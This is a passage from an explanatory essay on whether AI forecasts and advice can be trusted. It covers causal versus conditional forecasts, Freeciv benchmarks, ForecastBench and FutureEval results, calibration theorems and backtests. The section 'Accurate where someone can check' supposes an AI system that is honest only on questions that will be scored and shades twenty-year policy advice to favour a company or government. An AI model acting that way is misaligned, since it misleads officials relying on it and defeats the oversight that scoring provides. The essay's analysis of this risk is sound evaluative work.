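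Weather forecasters mostly avoid this problem. A hurricane forecast can prompt an evacuation, but it doesn't change the hurricane's path, so the National Hurricane Center can score its track forecasts however people respond.

### Outcomes seen only for the option chosen

American judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail a defendant before trial or release them, and the decision depends on what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether machine learning could improve these decisions. Data is plentiful, but the judges' own decisions produced it, so researchers can't observe whether jailed defendants would have committed crimes if released. This is known as the *selective labels* problem.

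The outcomes we see after a decision can be unrepresentative as well as incomplete. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper, and a judge releases 60 of them because of something not in the file, such as an employer who came to court to vouch for them. Six of the 60, or 10%, commit a crime. An algorithm trained on these outcomes will predict 10% for the other 40 as well, which makes the judge look too harsh. The true rate for those 40 might be 40% if they were released, but we can't observe it because they are in jail.

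Bail researchers can partly solve this problem because courts assign cases to judges almost at random. If a strict judge releases 70 in every 100 defendants and a lenient one releases 90, the lenient judge's cases show roughly how another 20 in every 100 would behave. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the near-random assignment of judges in New York City to correct for the missing outcomes, which made their algorithms' predictions more accurate. This method gives no information about the 10 in every 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge jails. Crises, unlike bail cases, are also not randomly assigned to hawkish and cautious governments.

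### When the conditional answer misleads

Governments tend to use blockades when war already looks likely, so comparing crises with blockades to crises without them is misleading. The table gives an invented history of 200 crises, half of them severe.

| | Blockade | No blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Severe crises | 40 wars in 80 (50%) | 14 wars in 20 (70%) |
| Mild crises | 2 wars in 20 (10%) | 16 wars in 80 (20%) |
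| All crises | 42 wars in 100 (42%) | 30 wars in 100 (30%) |

A forecaster who knows only this history should put the chance of war at 42% if there is a blockade and 30% if there is none. Both conditional forecasts are correct, and both would score well over many crises. An official who read them as advice would decide against a blockade.

She needs a *causal forecast*, a forecast of the difference that an action itself would make. Suppose severity is the only relevant difference between the blockaded crises and the rest. If governments had blockaded every crisis, war would have followed in ½ × 50% + ½ × 10% = 30% of them. If they had blockaded none, the figure would have been ½ × 70% + ½ × 20% = 45%. Blockades therefore cut the risk by 15 percentage points, even though war was more common where governments used them. Statisticians write the conditional probability as P(war | blockade) and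 the causal one as P(war | do(blockade)), where "do" means that someone imposes the blockade whatever the circumstances.

In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, describes asking Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 about a pause on training the most advanced AI systems, imposed by the US Congress before the end of 2026. The model put the chance of an AI accident causing more than $1 billion in damage at about 62% with a pause and 8% without one. It gave a pause only a 1.5% chance. The higher accident figure came from its reasoning that Congress would pass a pause only after a severe shock, which would probably come with heavy damage, and not from a prediction that the pause would cause accidents. FutureSearch considers the answer well reasoned but says it addresses the wrong question.

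FutureSearch's remedy is to have the AI system imagine being in the room with the decision maker and forecast the outcome of each option. The company says this works when one specific person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and cannot easily reverse the decision. The method therefore suits a charity considering a grant but is a poor fit for the blockade, because a cabinet decides, some of the context is secret and the navy can lift a blockade at short notice. FutureSearch also judges the method by the system's stated reasoning, because the outcomes of the options nobody chose are unknown here too.

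AI systems have had trouble even with conditional questions that don't involve causes. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully grasp the concept. Alexander gives no figures, and the models tested are now a year old. The researchers he spoke to expect gradual improvement and think AI systems are still worse than the top superforecasters at conditional questions, although they now rival them on ordinary ones.

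### Replaying history in a game

IARPA, the intelligence research agency behind the ACE tournament, also ran a programme called FOCUS on judging how history would have gone if someone had acted differently. Since nobody can re-run history, IARPA tested its methods by having hundreds of people forecast outcomes in complex simulations.

The Forecasting Research Institute does something similar with AI systems in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technologies, trade and fight over hundreds of turns. A player can save the game and continue from the same point twice, once with a single change and once without it. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) stopped games at turn 60, gave language models a written report on the state of the world, and asked them to forecast up to 210 turns ahead. In a pilot, they then edited saved games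 by either changing a civilisation's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury.

All nine models made somewhat better forecasts of the edited games, on average, when they were told about the edit. In a separate check on Claude Opus 4.5, adding a meaningless condition to the questions left its Brier score almost unchanged, at 0.165 against 0.169, so conditional wording alone did not make its forecasts worse. But with the change to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues present these pilots as demonstrations, too small to settle how good the models are.

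A larger test by a different group points the same way. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, made eleven kinds of edit to saved Freeciv games and compared each edited game with an unedited replay. They scored a model's forecasts of the effects as

1 − (sum of errors in the predicted effects) / (sum of the actual effects)

with every error and effect counted as positive. If a gift of gold leads to two extra cities and the model predicts five, the score is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. Always predicting no effect scores 0. With a full view of the world, all eleven models scored below zero, from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 to −0.65 for the weakest. Most could predict the direction of an effect better than chance but got its size badly wrong. They also changed their forecasts about as much after placebo edits, chosen to have little or no relevant effect, as after real ones. An adviser with this habit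 would tell the official that everything she does matters a great deal.

A model could have scored 0 by predicting no effect, so chance differences between replays don't account for the negative scores. Li and colleagues estimate that those differences would limit a perfect forecaster to about 0.39. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol with extra tools and a manual on the game scored 0.13.

They then tested advice directly. An AI player received plans from four advisers, and each plan ran four times for 20 turns. The table shows the advisers' skill at ordinary forecasts alongside how much their advice changed the player's score, compared with plans the player had revised by itself. Forecast skill is measured on a scale from a simple reference method (0%) to the estimated ceiling (100%).

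| Adviser | Ordinary forecasting | Change in score from advice |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | −0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | +1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | +1.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | +0.19 |

The adviser with the best forecasting record was the only one whose advice did harm. With four advisers and 36 games, this could be partly luck. An official would most like to compare advisers' forecasting records with the effects of their advice, but she cannot do so outside a game. Even good advisers sometimes erred. Opus saved two cities by telling the player to spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, while Sol recommended a tax, at the expense of research, to pay for defences against an attack that never came.

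Models also struggle when a policy reverses a trend. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models data from the rising phase of 50 simulated epidemics, each of which a public health measure later brought under control. The more capable models made worse forecasts because they extrapolated the growth more aggressively. When the growth was steady rather than accelerating, the more capable models did better. More capable models also made worse forecasts of real hyperinflations. When forecasting Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend and gave a median forecast about seven million times too high. A finance minister would be asking for advice because she was considering such a reform.

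If a later system does well at all of this, that would show it can separate the effect of an action from the circumstances in which people usually take it, at least where someone can check. It might still be unable to predict what a real blockade would do. Freeciv has fixed rules that a model can learn, and its computer players follow simple programs, whereas a real cabinet may have studied the last blockade and prepared for the next. Lee and colleagues warn that skill in the game may not carry over to opponents who adapt.

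Alexander suggests using Freeciv more modestly, to estimate how much to discount a system's ordinary forecasting record when it gives advice. Real politics is harder to forecast than the game, but the drop in accuracy from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones may be similar in both. That similarity is still a guess. Li and colleagues found that models' overall scores in their benchmark correlate strongly with three rankings of real-world forecasting, but each comparison covers only four to six models, and those rankings do not measure whether a model can predict the effects of real policies. A better check would be to have the same systems forecast the results of randomised trials before those results are reported.

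### Coin tosses, stages and similar cases

Randomised trials work because chance decides who gets the treatment. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on the danger of choosing policies by conditional prediction markets, uses the example of vitamin D. People with high levels die less often, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and trials suggest the vitamin itself helps only a little. If governments tossed a coin in every crisis to decide whether to impose a blockade, severe crises would be about equally common with and without blockades, and so would any other factor, including those nobody had thought to record.

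Given the invented history's risks of 30% and 45%, a trial would need about 160 crises with a blockade and 160 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes a test at the 5% significance level that allows for blockades doing harm as well as good. No minister would decide by coin toss when war is possible. If a government randomised only 5% of its decisions, it would need about 6,400 crises. It could more easily randomise small things, such as which border posts get extra patrols. Even a perfect trial would measure only the average effect, so the official still wouldn't know whether this particular blockade had prevented a war.

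She could also proceed in stages, stopping tankers at one port for a month before closing the rest. This gives her early outcomes and a chance to stop. Staging works best when the effects are local, as with fuel prices near each port, but the effects of war are not, and the neighbour may respond to the stage it expects next. A mild blockade might also fail, or provoke an attack that a full one would have deterred.

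Comparing similar cases requires no experiment. In the invented history, the official could compare only the severe crises, of which 50% ended in war with a blockade and 70% without. But only 20 severe crises had no blockade, so the 95% range for the effect runs from a 3-point increase in risk to a 43-point reduction. She also has to choose the right features to compare. If she leaves out something that ministers sensed but never wrote down, the comparison may mislead. If she includes only crises in which the neighbour's army stayed in barracks, she may remove the blockade's main effect from the comparison. An AI system could consider far more combinations of features than a person could, but it would face the same two difficulties.

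### Scoring the reasons for the advice

Another approach is to score the forecasts that can be checked and hope that the scores reflect the quality of the rest. Tetlock imagines forecasters who, just before the invasion of Iraq, predict both what would follow an invasion and what would follow without one. If some of them correctly predict the sectarian conflict after the invasion, it seems reasonable to give more weight to their forecasts about the world without one. The political scientist Robert Axelrod objected in the same discussion that this depends on whether the two forecasts draw on the same knowledge. Someone who understands Iraqi politics may be good at both, but predicting what Washington will do requires different expertise.

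Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, accept that there is no gold standard for judging claims about what would have happened, and settle for what they call a silver one. They used the views of American experts on China to estimate how far different schools would change their forecasts if history had gone differently. For the school most worried about China, the estimated chance of a Chinese military attack within ten years fell only from 39% to 32% if Taiwan had prepared better. These estimates reflect what experts believe, not what would have happened. The method could still help the official find disputes that matter less than the participants think.

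She can also break the advice into steps. The adviser presumably thinks that the blockade will halve the neighbour's fuel imports within three months, that the army will then cancel its exercises, and that the cabinet will agree to talks. She can soon check each step, and if fuel imports don't fall, that counts against the adviser's explanation whether or not there is a war. Axelrod makes a similar point about air crashes. Investigators cannot predict the next crash, but they can predict that replacing faulty speed sensors will make crashes rarer. But they rely on well-tested physics to connect the sensors to the crash, and nothing comparable connects fuel imports to a cabinet's decision.

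Early signs of success can also mislead. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of positions in eight strategy games. The position with the higher current score led to the worse outcome in 8% to 68% of pairs, depending on the game, and in about a quarter of pairs in Freeciv. When they showed leading AI models such misleading pairs from Freeciv, the models picked the better position only 26% to 34% of the time, well below chance, and warning them that scores can mislead hardly helped. A much smaller model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task got 77.5% right. They trained it on games played to the end, including many replays from saved positions, and a foreign ministry cannot obtain such data for its crises.

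## How far does the record of AI forecasters reach?

Strategic advice is hard to score, but AI systems now have a large public record on ordinary forecasts. In three comparisons during 2026, they matched the best human forecasters. The official might conclude that a system that predicts the next three months as well as anyone can also advise her about the next ten years.

### Level with the best humans

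In July several AI systems became statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Each round has 500 questions. A program generates half, the *dataset questions*, from public data on subjects such as armed conflict, share prices and the economy. The other half, the *market questions*, come from Polymarket, Metaculus and two similar platforms, and ask about events such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

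ForecastBench scores accuracy as 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the superforecasters' score as 68.9, the best AI system's as 68.8 and the average for ordinary people as 62.8. The top two scores both correspond to adjusted Brier scores of about 0.097. If the superforecasters and the best AI system typically disagree by ten percentage points, it would take tens of thousands of independent questions to tell which is better.

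The leading system in July came from the company Cassi AI. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would fall at least this far behind them by chance 41% of the time. So there was no good evidence of a difference in accuracy, though this doesn't show that they were equally accurate. On market questions alone, it ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI system had done before.

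Dataset questions cover up to eight dates, the furthest ten years away. But the test began in July 2024, so every forecast scored so far was for a date less than two and a half years ahead.

In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A cup has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. Metaculus (2026) scheduled the next season to run from 28 August to 1 January, so the forecasts reach at most about four months ahead.

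Fifty questions leave a lot of room for luck. Most entrants are also amateurs, a Metaculus engineer pointed out after an earlier cup, in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). Many skip most of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring cup. Only 54 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was 33rd among those too. Two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again midway through the summer. If luck alone ranked the 54 regulars, we would expect about two repeats (10 × 10/54), so four is only modest evidence that the leaders are better than the other regulars.

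FutureEval is probably the fairest of the three comparisons. Metaculus gives the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and to many bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The ten best-performing bots form the opposing team. In spring 2026, Metaculus used 99 shared questions, all of which resolved by May. One typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

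A team's score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability it gave to what happened and the probability the other team gave. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's average scores. The last column converts them into how much more probability the professionals typically gave to the actual outcome (12% more than 50% is 56%). The conversion is approximate because some questions ask for numbers.

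| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The summer's gap was practically a tie. At that margin, it would take about 1,150 questions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the professionals were better. Individual professionals still had a slight edge, since four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

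### A baseline from 2024

ForecastBench has little human data to compare with its AI results. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have been scored. AI systems have since answered other questions, up to 3,076 each. The organisers adjust for difficulty by comparing each forecaster with the market on the same questions. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market had 0.100, a lead of about 0.017, but with so few questions the 95% range for that lead is 0.002 to 0.035.

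Comparing the published index across dates is also misleading. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. The index depends on the average difficulty of all market questions so far, and the newer ones were harder.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 forecasts did not show superforecasters at their best, because they worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in making this argument because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its project's experiments did find that teams beat individuals. The ForecastBench comparison favors the humans in one respect, because it uses the median of the 39 forecasts, which is usually more accurate than a typical group member's forecast. The Forecasting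 Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### What does a forecaster add to the market price?

On each market question, forecasters see the platform's price from ten days before their forecast is due. Dominus calculated that someone who submitted this price every time would score about 70.9 on the index. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than copying the price would.

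Dominus also tested 527 entrants individually against the price on the day the forecast was due, and reports that 442 did significantly worse, while none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price entrants were shown, but the due-date price was slightly harder to beat because it reflected ten more days of news. Its Brier score was 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the price they were shown. Cassi and the superforecasters would both have done significantly better than the due-date price if tested alone, and testing them alone is reasonable because other people had singled them out beforehand.

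Weaker systems evidently rely heavily on the market price. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its own plain models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is hardly better than always saying 50%. These models lack the search tools that a system like Cassi's has, so better systems may depend on prices much less.

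Some entries look very much like copies of the market price. One anonymous system's forecasts were within half a percentage point of that price 67% of the time. This does not prove copying, since about half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster would give a similar probability on those.

An AI system can reasonably use a good market price as evidence. Superforecasters did too, and one wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right. But the official can read a price herself, so she needs to know how much the system adds to it. She also needs advice on questions that have no market, and a score that depends on prices is weak evidence of how well the system would do on those.

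Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on predicting the US central bank's interest rate decisions. The AI matched the market, and according to its own explanations, it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low nineties. The bank cut rates. One correct forecast at 100% is more a sign of the superforecasters' confidence than of their skill, though their forecast did at least differ from the market's.

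### How much better could they get?

None of these results shows that AI systems forecast better than the best people. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will never beat the best human forecasters by much, at least on geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* makes rough guesses at how well the best possible AI could forecast, one of them based on how far chess programs have surpassed human champions. It guesses that on questions where a good prediction market gives a 50% chance, such an AI would assign an average probability of between 54% and 62% to the actual outcome.

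That improvement would be fairly easy to detect, even though it sounds small. To average 54%, a calibrated system could assign 64% on half of these questions and 36% on the other half, because 0.64² + 0.36² ≈ 0.54. The Brier test described earlier would need about 290 such questions to show that the system was better than the market. If it averaged 62%, the test would need about 80. Testing could therefore identify a superhuman forecaster of short-range events within a year or so, if one exists. The official would still have to decide what she could infer from that result about anything else.

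### From three months to ten years

An argument from these contests to trust in strategic advice has to rely on several claims:

1. AI systems match the best humans on questions that resolve within months.
2. They do this through a general ability to forecast, and not mainly by looking things up or borrowing from markets.
3. The ability carries over to events many years away.
4. It carries over to situations without close precedents.
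5. A system that can predict what will happen can also tell which action would turn out best.

**Short-range accuracy.** The three contests had different questions, opponents and scoring rules, and in each the AI systems came close to a tie or did better. The baseline is old, each cup had few questions, and professionals still beat every bot, so there are reasons to doubt that machines have overtaken people. But the change in FutureEval between 2025 and 2026 would be hard to explain without a large improvement in the bots.

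**General ability.** In FutureEval, the bots had no access to the professionals' forecasts, and the questions ranged from elections and law to space and epidemics, so a bot would not get very far by looking up prices on a few topics. But much of the machines' advantage may come from diligence. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes how an agent from Preseen, an AI company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one cup question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He says a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. This skill is real, but it helps most when a document already contains part of the answer, and nobody has yet published such a document for 2036.

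De Neufville himself is more optimistic. He used to think that forecasting depended on hard-to-describe judgment gained from experience, but now suspects that people use such judgment mainly because proper analysis takes them too long. If he is right, a machine that can work out a base rate for every step of a forecast should do well on distant events too.

There is no scored record of AI forecasts over ten years, so the evidence has to come from human forecasters. Tetlock's proliferation experts beat the base rate over 25 years, presumably using the kind of knowledge that a language model could also acquire, but his border experts did no better than generalists. Small events also have longer to accumulate over ten years, and the base rates may change.

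In the meantime, the official can get long-range forecasts cheaply but cannot grade them. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked FutureSearch's system for the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of computing, it produced an estimate of 7%, citing 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. Their agreement adds little if all three relied on similar evidence. The FutureSearch output also included the caveat that nobody measures colds across the whole population, so it might be impossible to tell in 2040 which forecast was right. Testing systems on past decades would be quicker but has its own problems.

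New situations usually have familiar parts. A forecaster who has never seen a pandemic treaty can reason about how it differs from the many other treaties they have seen. De Neufville changed his mind about language models partly because they began to solve important open problems in mathematics, which they could not do by repeating what people had written.

On the other hand, forecasters with excellent records have repeatedly failed to foresee the progress of AI itself. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year at only 5%. The Millennium Problems are a short list of famous problems in mathematics. He counts this forecast among their underestimates. During the summer cup, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that a bot would win it at 15%. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large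 language models predict the future?*, recall a podcast in which the election forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen's estimate of one or two years was much closer.

These failures are not independent, since one surprise about the speed of progress would cause them all. Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that there is anything to explain. But he says that forecasters have underestimated AI every year, and they had a chance to correct themselves after each miss. This fairly frequent feedback did not fix the problem, perhaps because last year's error is a poor guide to how much to correct when the pace of progress keeps changing.

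The people who did foresee AI's progress have been worse at predicting politics and culture. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed forecast that the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Most of its technical claims held up, including that chatbots would develop into agents and that the largest training run of 2024 would use roughly 5×10²⁵ calculations. Its political and cultural claims mostly failed, including that the internet would split into separate ideological networks. *AI 2027*, a later forecast from Kokotajlo and colleagues, has been roughly on track technically, but it wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by the middle of 2026.

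So a good record in geopolitics did not carry over to AI, nor did a good record in AI carry over to politics. These examples are few and informal, and Nardo chose them knowing how they had turned out. They still suggest that some of what looks like general forecasting skill is knowledge of a particular subject. Crowd forecasts are uneven too. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports that, in a study of about a million resolved questions, collective forecasts were well calibrated in general but biased in some highly consequential areas.

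A good forecasting record does not guarantee good advice. In the strategy-game test described earlier, the adviser with the best forecasting record was the only one whose advice did harm. Recommending an action implies forecasting its results, so skill at forecasting should help, but predicting what an action will cause requires more than ordinary forecasting.

An official who is 80% confident of each of the five claims, given the ones before it, should be only about 33% confident that all five are true (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If one is false, the advice could still be good, but the contests would no longer be a reason to think so.

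Alexander, for example, asked the two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause in which his movement has invested heavily. FutureSearch's forecast was 1% and Preseen's was 2.2%. He decided that the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved themselves, and remained hopeful. He admits that this is "a bad look" for someone who criticises others for ignoring good forecasters. His reason is sound in general, but anyone who dislikes a forecast can use it, and only a record on questions of the same kind could show whether he was right to do so.

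### Can someone who knows nothing earn a good record?

So far we have assumed that a good record shows some knowledge. Economists and statisticians have proved that, for many tests, it need not.

Calibration is the easiest test to pass. A forecaster who always gives the base rate passes it as long as the base rate is stable. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become as well calibrated as she likes in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the weather each day to make her miscalibrated. She needs only a record of her past forecasts, their outcomes and a way to make random choices.

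The randomness is essential. If the enemy can tell what she is about to say, he can make it rain whenever she forecasts less than 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Rain will then follow all of her low forecasts and none of her high ones. He can't do this if she makes a random choice that he sees only after he has picked the weather.

Foster published a simpler version of the method the following year. In outline, the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. Suppose she has said 60% on 100 days, of which 70 were wet, and 70% on another 100 days, of which 60 were wet. That is ten wet days too many at 60% and ten too few at 70%, a total error of 20 days in 200. Today she tosses a coin to choose between the two numbers.

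| Today's weather | Total error if she says 60% | Total error if she says 70% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20.4 | 19.7 | 20.05 |
| Dry | 19.4 | 20.7 | 20.05 |

If it rains after she says 60%, for example, the excess at 60% grows by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Whether or not it rains, the total error grows by only 0.05 on average. If she keeps doing this, her error per day, now 0.10, will fall towards 0.05, and she can make that limit as small as she wants by using a finer scale of numbers. When the two errors differ in size, she has to favour the number with the smaller error. Unless one of her numbers is already exactly right, she can always find a suitable pair of neighbouring numbers, because a forecast of 0% can only be too low and a forecast of 100% can only be too high.

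This forecaster is calibrated but has no insight. In a place where it rains at random on 40% of days, she will end up saying about 40% most of the time. Alvaro Sandroni showed in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (2003) that testing for something else as well, such as discrimination, does not solve the problem if the test must also be fair to genuine experts.

Suppose a pass-fail test looks at forecasts and outcomes over a fixed number of days, and anyone who states the true probabilities will pass at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni proved that a forecaster with no knowledge can also pass about 95% of the time, whatever happens, by choosing her forecasts at random in a particular way.

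The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature had to reveal the true probabilities first, the forecaster could repeat them and would pass 95% of the time. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that in a game of this kind, a player who can randomise loses nothing by moving first. So the forecaster must have a randomised strategy that does as well without knowing the probabilities, though finding it could take an enormous amount of computing.

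If the official required only a Brier score below 0.1, an ignorant forecaster would often fail, but so would an expert on fair coins, who correctly says 50% every time and scores 0.25. This test is unfair to experts on unpredictable events, so Sandroni's theorem does not apply to it. The unfairness hardly matters for weather, since nobody wants to buy forecasts of events as unpredictable as coin tosses. It matters more for wars, because if they are largely a matter of chance, a strict requirement will reject the best possible forecaster, while a lenient one might accept someone with no knowledge.

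### Why a rival helps

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) that comparing two forecasters avoids this difficulty. Their test is similar to the likelihood ratios the official used earlier to compare A and B.

Suppose A knows that the true chance of rain is p, and B, who knows nothing, says q. Rain multiplies the odds on B by q/p, and a dry day multiplies them by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The average multiplier is

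p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1

B's odds therefore do not grow on average, no matter how B chooses q. So the chance that they ever reach 20 times their starting value is at most 1 in 20, however long the contest lasts. If B's forecasts keep differing noticeably from A's, the odds will move in A's favour, and the official can work out in advance how many days to allow. B can avoid losing only by giving nearly the same forecasts as A, and then the official loses little by listening to B.

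A forecaster can't succeed in a contest by tossing coins, because it would have to match a rival's knowledge day by day, which a test of a single forecaster doesn't require. This is a good reason to prefer contests such as FutureEval to a certificate that a system is "well calibrated".

Comparing two forecasters shows which is better informed only if at least one of them is informed. If both are ignorant, the official will still see one ahead of the other. B can also defeat the test entirely by copying A's forecasts, as some ForecastBench entrants may be doing with market prices. Metaculus was right to prevent this by hiding the professionals' answers from the bots. Adding a rival forecaster also does not shorten the wait for outcomes.

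### Accurate where someone can check

A forecaster can also know a great deal and not say what she knows. An AI system could give its honest best estimate on every question that will resolve within a year, but shade its advice on twenty-year policies to favour a company or government. It might do so because its developer wanted it to, because someone had tampered with it, or because its training had gone wrong without anyone noticing.

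The official can compare two hypotheses about this system, that it is honest everywhere and that it is honest only where someone can check. Both predict the same answers to the questions she can score, so every outcome has a likelihood ratio of 1, and no number of outcomes would change her odds. Brier's score rewards forecasters for stating what they believe, but only on forecasts that someone will eventually score.

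AI forecasters could give persuasive but wrong advice even if nobody intended harm. Developers can train a system to be accurate where outcomes are available, but for questions about the distant future they may have to rely on whether people find its answers convincing. Harford finds the prospect of very accurate forecasts from systems that the world's most powerful companies control "not wholly reassuring". Goldman advises novices to look for signs of interest or bias in human experts, and the same advice applies to these companies.

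If a system could not predict which of its answers people would later check, it would have to answer every question honestly to protect its record. Teachers apply the same idea when they mark a random sample of homework. But a question about the effects of an alliance in 2046 includes the date, so the system can infer that no one will be able to score its answer for twenty years.

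## Can long-range skill be tested without waiting for the outcome?

A forecast about an alliance in 2046 will not resolve for twenty years, but anyone can look up what happened to an alliance formed in 2006. The official could therefore give a system only what people knew in 2006 and ask it about the next twenty years. This is a *backtest*, a test in which a forecaster predicts past events using only information available beforehand. It removes the wait for an outcome, but only if the forecaster doesn't know what happened. People can't forget the last twenty years, but developers can in principle withhold that knowledge from a machine by controlling what it is trained on and what it can look up.

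### A backtest step by step

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes FABench, a backtest with 287 yes-or-no questions, all set on 1 July 2026. AI agents wrote 254 of them, and the other 33 came from Polymarket. One question is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first reported for the first quarter. The answer came out on 13 August.

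For regular announcements like this one, a fixed rule sets the threshold from figures published before 1 July, so the outcome cannot influence it. A second agent then checks that the question is clear and was still open on that date.

The forecasting system can research each question with up to 100 searches and page views. Half the search results come from an archive of about 20 million news pages, all captured before 1 July, and 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood then. The other half come from the live web, where an old page may have changed since. To prevent leaks, an AI reviewer reads each live page and withholds it if it contains information from after 1 July. The reviewer sees neither the question nor the answer, so it cannot favour pages that support the correct answer. It withheld 16% of roughly 300,000 pages. Prediction-market sites are blocked so the system cannot copy their prices.

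The system then outputs a probability, which is scored immediately. The table uses ForecastBench's scale without its adjustment for difficulty. On this scale, always answering 50% gives a score of 50.

| Model | Without research | With research |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 57.2 |
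| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.3 | 51.8 |

The answer was "yes" to 62% of the questions, so forecasting 62% every time would have scored about 51.5. Relative to that baseline, the best system had a skill of roughly 0.27. Research helped every model, and the models that read the most pages tended to gain the most. On the 54 questions with a matching Polymarket price, the best three systems scored slightly above the market, but that is far too few questions to show that they were better.

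Research helped little or made forecasts worse on the geopolitics questions, of which there were only 15. Wang and colleagues suggest that news coverage of open conflicts is mostly commentary and competing predictions. If so, research would help the official least with her main concern.

FABench's deadlines fall between 2 and 184 days after the forecast date. Today's models can't be backtested much further ahead, because the questions must be about events after a model's training data ends. GPT-6 Astra's data ends in April 2026, so by December the longest fair backtest covers seven or eight months. A ten-year backtest of that model will become possible only in 2036, when ten-year forecasts made in 2026 also resolve. Backtests make it much quicker to compare new models on short-range questions, but they do not shorten the wait for long-range ones unless the model is trained only on data at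 least a decade old.

### How the future leaks in

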